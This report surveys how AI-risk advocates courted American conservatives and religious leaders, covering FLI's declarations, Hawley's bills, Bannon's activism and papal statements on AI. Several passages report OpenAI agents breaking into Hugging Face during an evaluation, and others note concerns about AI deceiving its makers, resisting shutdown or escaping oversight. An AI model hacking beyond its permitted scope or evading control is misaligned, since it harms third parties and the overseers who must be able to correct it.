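# Communicating AI Risk to Conservative and Religious Audiences

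## Who is trying to reach conservatives and believers about AI risk, and why?

Since 2025, people who want governments to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to win over the American political right and religious communities, two audiences outside their usual circle. These AI safety advocates worry above all about catastrophic AI risk, the danger that advanced AI causes mass harm, up to human extinction, through misuse or because people lose control of it. They pay most attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do any mental task about as well as a skilled person, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly everything. AI companies hope to build both.

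Conservatives and believers already had their own worries about AI, many of them about everyday life. A pastor who fears what chatbots do to lonely teenagers may have no opinion about extinction, and a voter who fears extinction may still dislike a particular bill. Concern about AI in general, concern about catastrophic risk and support for a given law therefore each need separate evidence.

### The reasoning behind the outreach

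The strategy depends on three steps. Someone an audience already trusts, such as a minister or talk-show host, raises the issue. Members of that audience take it up and press their representatives. Those representatives then act.

The first step assumes that trust carries over from one subject to another. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, relied on this assumption when it started a program for clergy in October 2025. It wrote in *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) that many communities place great trust in their clergy, who often wish to speak about AI but have few good materials to draw on. The assumption is plausible, though a congregation may trust its pastor on marriage and scripture without deferring to him on machine learning.

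The second step assumes that people who agree will also care enough to act. This is a problem for advocates because the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That ranking may help explain why so many appeals to conservatives begin with children and work.

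The third step holds only if legislators fear or respect these constituents more than they fear donors, party leaders or the president. Chris MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Chow (2025), in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, that some members of Congress are "really guided by their faith", so a faith leader can move them directly. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, that her union alone can exert only so much pressure, but lawmakers would get nervous if other unions, religious organizations and allies from across the aisle joined it.

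The main reason to reach conservatives in particular was that they held power. Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress from January 2025. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2025) complained that most people in AI safety advocacy leaned left and were ignoring potential allies. Republicans cannot easily do without white evangelicals, who make up roughly a quarter of American voters by the estimate that Chow cites.

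The advocates' reputation gave them a further reason to look for other messengers. Some of their best-known funders belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and its critics on the right see it as a progressive project. But a messenger whom conservatives trust may not deliver the message other advocates want. Miller, himself a conservative, told the conference that most American AI developers were "liberal Bay Area atheists" and included rationalists, an online community with close ties to AI safety research, among those who would make superintelligence their god. Kaj Sotala, a reader on the forum where Miller posted the text of his talk, objected that it would lead sympathetic listeners to discount the people who had worked hardest on the problem. Miller answered that regulation and treaties were not enough, and that society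 had to stigmatize anyone building superintelligent systems.

### Factions on the right

"Conservatives" covers people who want opposite things from AI policy. The populist right distrusts large companies, including technology companies, and puts workers, families and the nation first. Steve Bannon, host of the *War Room* podcast, is among its best-known voices. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who want AI built fast with little regulation. One of them is David Sacks, whom Trump made his "AI czar". Religious conservatives judge AI by its effects on family, work, worship and human dignity. Security hawks care first about American power, so they may want both faster development and tighter control.

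These categories overlap in practice, and free-market groups are another bloc. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity (2026) and its allies urged Congress to adopt temporary preemption, a federal rule that stops states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws. Some religious conservatives did not start out as critics of the administration. In *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), their advice to the White House, Michael Toscano and Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, praised the administration for emphasizing human flourishing.

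### Three public appeals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, was involved in all three of the main appeals. In 2023 it published a widely read call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.

On May 21, 2025, the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump an open letter, which FLI hosts as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at his first inauguration. Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that FLI's representatives passed the letter to journalists. About thirty people have signed it, from Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, to a man who describes himself only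 as "Christian and father".

The ministers made a modest request. They wanted Trump to convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, so that ethicists and people of faith could consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They did not want a slowdown. "There is no alternative. We must win," they wrote of the AI race, though they added that victory must not come at any cost. They addressed catastrophic risk by rejecting "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", but they proposed no law against building them. They also did not explain what the country should do if winning the race required such machines, which is an awkward omission because Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI first.

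By October 2025 Moore had gone further, signing a one-sentence FLI statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. (FLI's website now dates the statement's release to March 2026.) Other signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. In a comment included in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Moore repeated the May letter's sentence about uncontrollable machines almost word for word, then called the creation of superintelligence "unacceptably dangerous and immoral".

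The signatories described their demand in different ways. Kim warned against racing ahead without "clear and morally informed parameters", which sounds milder than a prohibition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The statement is still good evidence that some prominent religious conservatives share the advocates' central fear, because it covers nothing else. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* treated it as further evidence that concern is strong among the religious right. A few leaders' signatures are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and Transformer disclosed that FLI gives money to its publisher.

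The third appeal began with a private meeting of about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in early January 2026. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organizers, and none knew beforehand who else would be there. Participants told Nguyen that Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, had invited them and had earlier held a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan. FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, said corporate interests had always ended up dominating other events.

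The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI published on March 4. Its 33 principles fall under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the protection of human experience, liberty, and corporate accountability. More than 900 individuals and 313 organizations have since signed. They include Bannon, Beck, Moore, Kim, Weingarten's union, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also signed, although the industry was absent from New Orleans.

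Some of the principles address catastrophic risk. They would prohibit superintelligence on much the same terms as the October statement, require off-switches, and ban systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. But most of the principles concern other things, such as monopolies, privacy, legal personhood for AI, and chatbots that exploit children's attachment. Someone who cares only about children could sign in good faith, so a signature here is weaker evidence of fear of extinction than a signature on the October statement. It is also weak evidence about legislation, because the principles are not a bill.

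At least 94% of those at the meeting approved each position in the declaration. That is striking for such a mixed group, though FLI had chosen the guests. Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent who attended, doubted that anyone could engineer a movement from above: "The only thing you can do is inspire it." FLI is also trying advertising, and planned to spend up to $8 million on a campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

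### Standing organizations and their money

Several organizations do the slower work between open letters. Of these, the Faith Family Technology network has the boldest reported record. AI and Faith's *Responsible AI with a Lens on Children and the Family* names Ben Olsen as the network's founder. Toscano, who also directs the technology program at the Institute for Family Studies, runs it with Brad Littlejohn. The network brings together policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders of many faiths each week.

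Chow credits the network with three interventions in 2025. Members wrote and circulated letters from faith leaders against preemption, kept a back channel to the team behind Bannon's podcast, and formed a working group that shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions. If that is right, a fairly small network had considerable influence in Congress. But Chow quotes the network's leaders and nobody from Hawley's office. MacKenzie's remark that faith leaders have helped ARI's work calls for similar caution, because most claims of influence in this field come from participants, who have reason to think well of their own efforts.

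In June 2025 the Logos & Sofia Coalition (2025) asked Congress in a letter to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On November 24, 43 faith leaders sent congressional leaders a similarly worded letter asking them to keep preemption of state AI laws out of the annual defense bill. The Word & Wisdom Coalition led the November effort, and MacKenzie publicized it for ARI in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*. The signers included Kim, Toscano, Mat Staver of the legal group Liberty Counsel, two leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and nearly twenty rabbis.

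"We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it," says a letter hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025). It asks Congress to protect children from predatory digital environments, people from fake intimate images, workers from opaque algorithms, and states from losing their powers. It does not mention extinction or loss of control. The letter is therefore strong evidence of support for one position on one law, but no evidence of views on catastrophic risk, even though an AI safety group promoted it. In April 2026, ARI publicized another letter, in which 20 religious leaders told Congress that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine" (Axios, 2026). They wanted enforceable rules on autonomous weapons.

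Two projects work inside congregations. IST runs one of them with AI and Faith, a group of religious scholars and technologists. For the pilot year, they chose non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, all near large technology centers. They plan discussion guides, short videos and reading lists, plus a hub that points members toward public comment periods and other ways to take part in policy. The hub puts the second step of the strategy into practice. The work has moved slowly. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*, written after the pope's 2026 encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on AI, still described IST's curriculum pilots as upcoming.

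The Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, convened Faith Leaders for Secure AI. It wrote in a draft of the project's web page, "Pulpits reach where policy can't." The project offers pastors a handbook with sermon starters and an eight-week study course, and tells them that joining commits them to no party or platform. Its founding voice is Michael Grayston, a Texas pastor who told Chow in 2025 that he worried teenagers would confide in chatbots and grow more isolated. The event page for the Alliance's *Virtual Convening*, its first gathering, lists 59 people as attending, a small start for a project based on pastors' reach.

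Some of the funding is public. FLI funds the IST project through a grant program and employs its own liaison to faith groups in the United States. The groups also have people in common. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI sits on the project's steering committee, according to IST's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* that the Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition of conservative groups that launched in March 2026, planned to spend at least eight figures that year on protecting children from AI.

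Humans First has the most disputed origins. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that it grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which received early funding from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It began as a left-right alliance, then became a conservative group in the spring of 2026 under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran and Trump ally. In May it organized a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Some other Trump supporters suspect that the group is a liberal campaign posing as a conservative one. Kremer replied that it had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she arrived and had taken no money from Moskovitz.

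### What churches and AI companies did on their own

Some of this concern began among religious leaders themselves, years before the advocates' outreach. In 2019, about 65 evangelical leaders endorsed a statement of principles on AI from the Southern Baptists' public policy arm, Christianity Today (2019) reported. They wanted churches to engage with the technology early instead of reacting once it had affected their communities. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the country, made the same point in a 2023 resolution that called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* describes the resolution as probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denomination. In June 2026, the convention addressed technology as a pastoral matter in a resolution on the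 importance of in-person church, Baptist Messenger reported.

Kim has also been active outside FLI's campaigns. In October 2025 he joined a multifaith meeting in Rome that the American Security Foundation convened, and signed a joint statement on AI ethics there, as he recalled in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026). Deseret News (2025) reported that participants argued the race to build the dominant model was taking priority over protecting children.

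In some churches, the congregation raised the subject of AI before the pastor did. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, told about 150 worshippers that "AI wants to be God" and tied the technology to the Book of Revelation. He told Higgins (2026), in *AI Has a God Problem*, that their questions had prompted the sermon and that in some 50 years of preaching he had never heard so much anxiety about anything. It is unclear whether such a sermon leads toward lobbying, since people who see AI as part of the end times may conclude that no bill can stop it.

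AI companies have also approached religious leaders. In late March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, hosted about 15 Catholic and Protestant figures for a two-day summit at its headquarters, including a private dinner with senior researchers. Participants said in a Washington Post report, republished by Business Report (2026), that the company's staff wanted advice on Claude's moral and spiritual development. Brian Green, a Catholic technology ethicist who attended, recalled that some guests first wondered whether the company was looking for political allies. In remarks that the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics reproduced in *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, he called the staff "very sincere" but thought they had blind spots.

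That spring, Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to a broader meeting in New York, the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, with Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox, Latter-day Saint and other groups. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organized it and hopes for a set of norms that companies will follow. In *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, FLI's faith liaison, Brian Boyd, said he saw some public relations in the companies' interest and some earnest questioning. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, was harsher: "At best it's a distraction." Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that people discussing how to make these systems good assume companies will build them, when people still need to ask whether they should.

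## What have Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon and other populist Republicans done about AI?

The advocates ultimately aim to persuade legislators, and Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, is the most prominent Republican to have taken up their cause. He has introduced bills, held hearings and opened an investigation. Steve Bannon holds no office, so he works through his show, public letters and his access to Trump. Both men distrust Silicon Valley and worry about workers, but they talk about catastrophic risk very differently.

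### Hawley's priorities

In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, an op-ed for The Free Press, Hawley (2026) discussed jobs, data centers and safety, in that order. He opened with Festus, Missouri, where the city council approved a $6 billion data center and voters then removed every incumbent up for reelection. He argued that work gives people independence and a place in their community, so a universal basic income could not replace it. He wanted the law to make data centers supply their own power and protect household electricity rates.

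Hawley was talking about children's safety. He told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him toward suicide, and wrote that AI's most dangerous frontier was "your child's bedroom". He also warned of rule by technology companies. Although the op-ed's title sounds like a warning about runaway machines, he did not mention AI escaping its makers.

In a February 2026 interview with the magazine Compact, Hawley said others knew more about the technical and national security risks and put job loss at the top of his own list. He also called his Christian faith "pretty central" to his thinking and drew three tests from it: whether a technology respects each person's dignity, protects meaningful work and helps the poor. All three apply more readily to layoffs and chatbots than to extinction. There is also a political calculation. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's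 anti-AI strategy* (2026) described him as a possible presidential contender betting that children's safety, job fears and rising costs would turn his party against Big Tech.

Hawley's work in the Senate goes further than the op-ed. He opened an investigation after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. At a hearing on September 30, he imagined an agent crashing a hospital emergency room or shutting down a bank, and said the people who made it should be responsible, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Hawley therefore addresses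 loss of control, but he treats it much like a product liability problem.

### How the Risk Evaluation Act would work

Hawley's main bill on catastrophic risk is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which he introduced in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs exceed. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it.

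Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies such a system would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. They would have to hand over the system's code, training data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and design details on request. A developer that refused could not release the system outside the company, and open-source publication would count as release. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no minimum test result for release, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a system that had done badly on every test.

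The testers would look for "adverse AI incidents", such as loss of control, deception by an AI system, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. The last three are usual concerns of Hawley's. The definition of loss of control is loose, because it includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which chatbots constantly do in harmless ways.

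Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and update it every year. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, including AI that matches people at most tasks without surpassing them, if it can also work autonomously for long stretches and might alter itself to escape oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

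AI safety advocates liked the bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a largely enthusiastic assessment, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), though it criticized the lack of any requirement for developers to disclose information before they train a system or use it internally. The Hugging Face break-in shows why that omission matters. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, according to the independent evaluator METR, and a bar on outside release does not cover that kind of use.

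In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal cited such incidents in a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill tracker Modern Action lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

### The GUARD Act and other child-safety bills

Hawley's GUARD Act has gone further. It would ban AI companions for minors and expose companies to criminal penalties if their chatbots make sexual advances to children or encourage them to hurt themselves. The Faith Family Technology network says it helped shape the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in April 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. In his June op-ed, Hawley complained of pressure to keep it from a floor vote.

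Related bills have also won votes by wide margins. The House "overwhelmingly approved" a package on children's online safety in late June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously passed its own package, which would require AI companies to offer family accounts that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the chambers disagree over whether companies should have a legal duty to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors.

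The objections are about method, since nobody in this debate defends chatbots that harm children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argued that age checks and blanket bans had already proved ineffective for social media. She preferred parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

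### Bannon, Joe Allen and *War Room*

Bannon treats AI as a far more important issue than Hawley does. He told Jon Stokes, a technology writer and AI entrepreneur, in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* that it is "the central issue of our time". He objects partly on religious grounds, because he thinks people who build superhuman machines are trying to do what belongs to God, and that nobody could reverse the result: "We are summoning the demon." He also presents the fight as one over whether "the tech bros" or the American people run the country.

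Much of this is opposition to transhumanism. Blaze Media reported that Joe Allen defined transhumanism on a podcast as the quest to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". Allen covered the subject for *War Room* as a specialist who could explain it to a populist audience. He also organized around the subject. When Amy Kremer appeared on War Room's *Episode 5289* (2026) in April, the program introduced Humans First as "Joe Allen's new group".

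Stokes, a Christian who does not believe superintelligence is coming, compared the talk of demons to ghost stories around a campfire, but he expected the religious language to be politically powerful. He also faulted Bannon for telling reporters that data centers are draining aquifers, when they use well under 1% of the country's fresh water. Some people who use similar religious language want less government action than Bannon does. Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy advocate, called transhumanism a threat "from the pathetic boardrooms of hell" but supports AI research and wants the country to stay ahead of its adversaries.

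Bannon's demands are more specific than his rhetoric. In May 2026 he signed the Humans First letter, which called for mandatory approval of powerful models and justified it by comparing them to nuclear materials and aviation. Around three dozen church leaders also signed, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. In September Bannon followed Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, onto the stage at an event that FLI organized. Sanders wanted action from Congress and a treaty with China. Bannon preferred an executive order because legislation would "take a while", Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips and AI technology before turning to rules at home, according to Curi (2026) in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at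 D.C. summit*.

### The fight over state laws

Republicans first split openly over AI when Congress considered preempting state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed a version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter pause with him, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

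The dissenters gave different reasons. Blackburn argued that Congress should not stop states from protecting children and artists before it had passed protections of its own. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known it contained the moratorium, which she called a violation of states' rights. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also objected. But the final count made the agreement look greater than it was, because by then the moratorium was certain to fail and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

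House leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill that fall but gave up in early December, after Hawley, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis and others objected. Trump then signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funds. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order depends on lawsuits and financial pressure. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay hostile to Trump's AI policy, describes the order as an attempt to enforce a rule that Congress would not pass.

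In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Republicans who opposed the earlier moratorium because it offered nothing in return might accept this trade, but those who opposed it to protect states' rights have no reason to. Senator Blackburn seems to be in the first group. A draft bill from her office includes the GUARD Act and an evaluation program with the same headings as Hawley and Blumenthal's.

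### The tech right's case

The tech right's strongest argument is that if American rules slow down American companies and Chinese companies keep going, dangerous systems will arrive anyway, and the Chinese Communist Party will have more say over how people use them. Cruz also points to the 1990s, when, by his account, the United States left the internet largely alone, Europe regulated early, and the American economy pulled ahead. Most Republicans at Hawley's September hearing were closer to this view than to his. Joni Ernst of Iowa granted that people had fears about AI but said the country must not fall behind China.

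Sacks argued in December 2025 that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another and serve customers in all fifty, so AI is interstate commerce and Congress should regulate it. Otherwise, the strictest large state effectively sets the national rules, and a start-up needs lawyers for every state's version. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety alone.

Sacks also distrusts AI companies that ask for regulation. Google or Anthropic can afford audits and licenses that would bankrupt a small competitor, so rules meant to restrain the largest developers may protect them instead. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing in November 2026, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Stokes, who wants AI to stay open and decentralized, made the same charge against the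 big labs.

These serious objections apply more to some proposals than others. The Risk Evaluation Act would be a single federal rule, its threshold would exempt small developers, and it would not stop anyone from training a model. The China argument is much stronger against halting data center construction. The problem of fifty sets of state rules is a reason to have one federal standard, which the 2025 moratorium did not provide.

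### Trump's changing line

Trump has heard from both sides. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a White House correspondent, told Bannon's audience in January 2026 that four coalitions were competing for the president's attention on AI, with three united against the one that wanted speed (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). In May, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI (Fortune, 2026). On June 2 he signed one that set up a framework for the government to engage with advanced models before their release (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). But Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that the framework was voluntary on paper, so Bannon and his co-signers had not won the mandatory approval they wanted.

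On September 14 Trump wrote that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. He was responding to AI industry leaders who had just called for a slowdown. About two weeks later he hosted AI executives as they signed what he called a "morally binding" commitment to internal controls and audits.

By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He now conceded that someone should manage the danger he had once dismissed, but he had not accepted the binding limits on developers that Hawley and Bannon want.

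### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, and will take control in January. The clearest evidence about AI comes from local ballots. CNBC counted 41 measures on data centers in ten states, and voters sided against the centers in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, found little sign that AI had decided other contests, apart from some local races. It also said that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. Opponents of data centers mostly cite electricity bills, water and pollution, so these votes are weak evidence about whether voters fear catastrophe.

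Hawley urged Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority, and called for a moratorium on data centers. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) named two Republicans as possible allies, though their positions fall short of a national moratorium. Roger Marshall of Kansas has said he would support local moratoriums. Jon Husted of Ohio wants technology companies to pay for the power that data centers need. Trump said he would have signed Husted's bill, which failed in the Senate.

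### Bills and laws

| Measure | Main concern | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Catastrophic risk, with jobs and civil liberties | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| AI agent hacking bill (Hawley, Murphy) | Liability for rogue agents | Introduced, fall 2026 |
| "Kill switch" bill (Nathaniel Moran, Republican, and Ted Lieu, Democrat) | Loss of control | Proposed in the House |
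| GUARD Act (Hawley) | Children and chatbots | Senate Judiciary Committee, 22–0, April 2026 |
| Senate online safety package (Blackburn and others) | Children online, including chatbots | Senate Commerce Committee, unanimous, August 2026; House passed a weaker version in June |
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley, Richard Durbin) | Product liability for AI harms | Introduced, 2025 |
| GRID Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Electricity prices | Introduced, February 2026 |

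None of these steps created a law. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Its lead Republican sponsor was Cruz, the Senate's chief advocate of preemption, so a senator can support protecting people from one AI harm without supporting regulation of AI developers in general.

Hawley ranks jobs first among AI issues, but there has been little legislation on them. He does have a bill on reporting AI's effects on employment. Child-safety bills have passed committees with no votes against them. According to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bills on catastrophic risk still had no timetable for a vote as of September 2026, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier.

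## What have the popes and the Rome Call said about AI, and does it cover catastrophic risk?

The Vatican was working on AI ethics years before Congress took much interest, and two popes have asked governments to regulate the technology. The popes have said far less about catastrophic risk than about AI in general. Two Vatican offices took catastrophic risk seriously in a January 2025 note, but Pope Leo XIV did not mention AGI or superintelligence in his 2026 encyclical, which has much more authority.

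### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Rome Call is a short statement of principles for people who build and use AI. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body best known for its work on medical ethics, promoted it and gathered the first signatures on February 28, 2020. *The First Signatories* (Rome Call for AI Ethics) lists five people: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the academy's president; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Dongyu Qu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation. On the Call's first anniversary, FAO (2021) noted that Pope Francis had endorsed the text.

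Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan ethicist who later advised Francis on AI, helped write the Rome Call. He teaches at the Gregorian University in Rome and was a corresponding member of the academy, according to Sapienza University of Rome, which has since joined the Call. The signatories promised to promote "algor-ethics", Benanti's word for building ethical judgment into the design of algorithms.

They defined it through six principles, which Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* sets out:

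- Transparency: people must be able to get an explanation of how a system works.
- Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of everyone, so that everyone can benefit.
- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: they must not build in bias or act on it.
- Reliability: systems must work dependably.
- Security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

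The current version, Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The Call*, replaces the principle of responsibility with accountability and explains that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". The principles apply both to a program that scores loan applications and to a superintelligence. A system that escaped its developers would clearly violate the principles on reliability and accountability, but they don't limit how capable a system may become or specify when a developer should stop.

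The Rome Call has gained supporters well beyond the Catholic Church. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it at the Vatican in January 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions joined them at a ceremony in Hiroshima in July 2024. Cisco, the networking company, also signed in 2024. Representatives of 36 universities attended a summit on putting the principles into practice, according to Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*.

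Signatories commit to the principles voluntarily, and nobody inspects their compliance or penalizes them for breaking their word. Fortune (2020) predicted at the launch that critics would find the Call vague, impractical and unenforceable, as they had found other ethical charters for AI. It also noted that Microsoft and IBM belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry group that some critics accused of using its influence to water down regulation. The Call is open to the same suspicion, because a company that signs alongside an archbishop gains moral cover and can tell legislators that it has already bound itself. Smith told The Wall Street Journal (*Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, 2020) that signing affirmed Microsoft's commitment to develop AI "with a clear focus on ethical issues", which commits the company to very little.

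Defenders of the Call reply that it opened a lasting channel between the Church and the companies. *The race to AGI-pill the pope*, Hart's report for The Verge, gives this some support. It describes the links between the Vatican and technology executives under Francis as well documented, and cites news reports that they continue under Leo. Priests can use such a channel to admonish executives, but executives can also use it to lobby the Vatican.

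### Francis and *Antiqua et nova*

Francis wanted more than voluntary principles. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, he asked countries to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. That June he became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He called AI "an exciting and fearsome tool" and warned that people would face a future without hope if they lost the power to make decisions about their own lives and came to depend on the choices of machines. He also asked the leaders to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

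Francis feared that people would lose control by handing their decisions over to AI. AI safety advocates also fear that a system will take control against its makers' wishes, by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. A society might avoid the first danger by keeping its judges, doctors and generals in charge, and still face the second.

The fullest treatment of AI from his papacy is the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a 117-paragraph note from its offices for doctrine and for culture and education. It covers schools, deepfakes, surveillance, energy use and much else, and discusses existential risk in the section on war. *Antiqua et nova* argues that it is "a small step" from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It reports that some AI researchers therefore see a risk to entire regions or to humanity itself, and concludes that "this danger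 demands serious attention."

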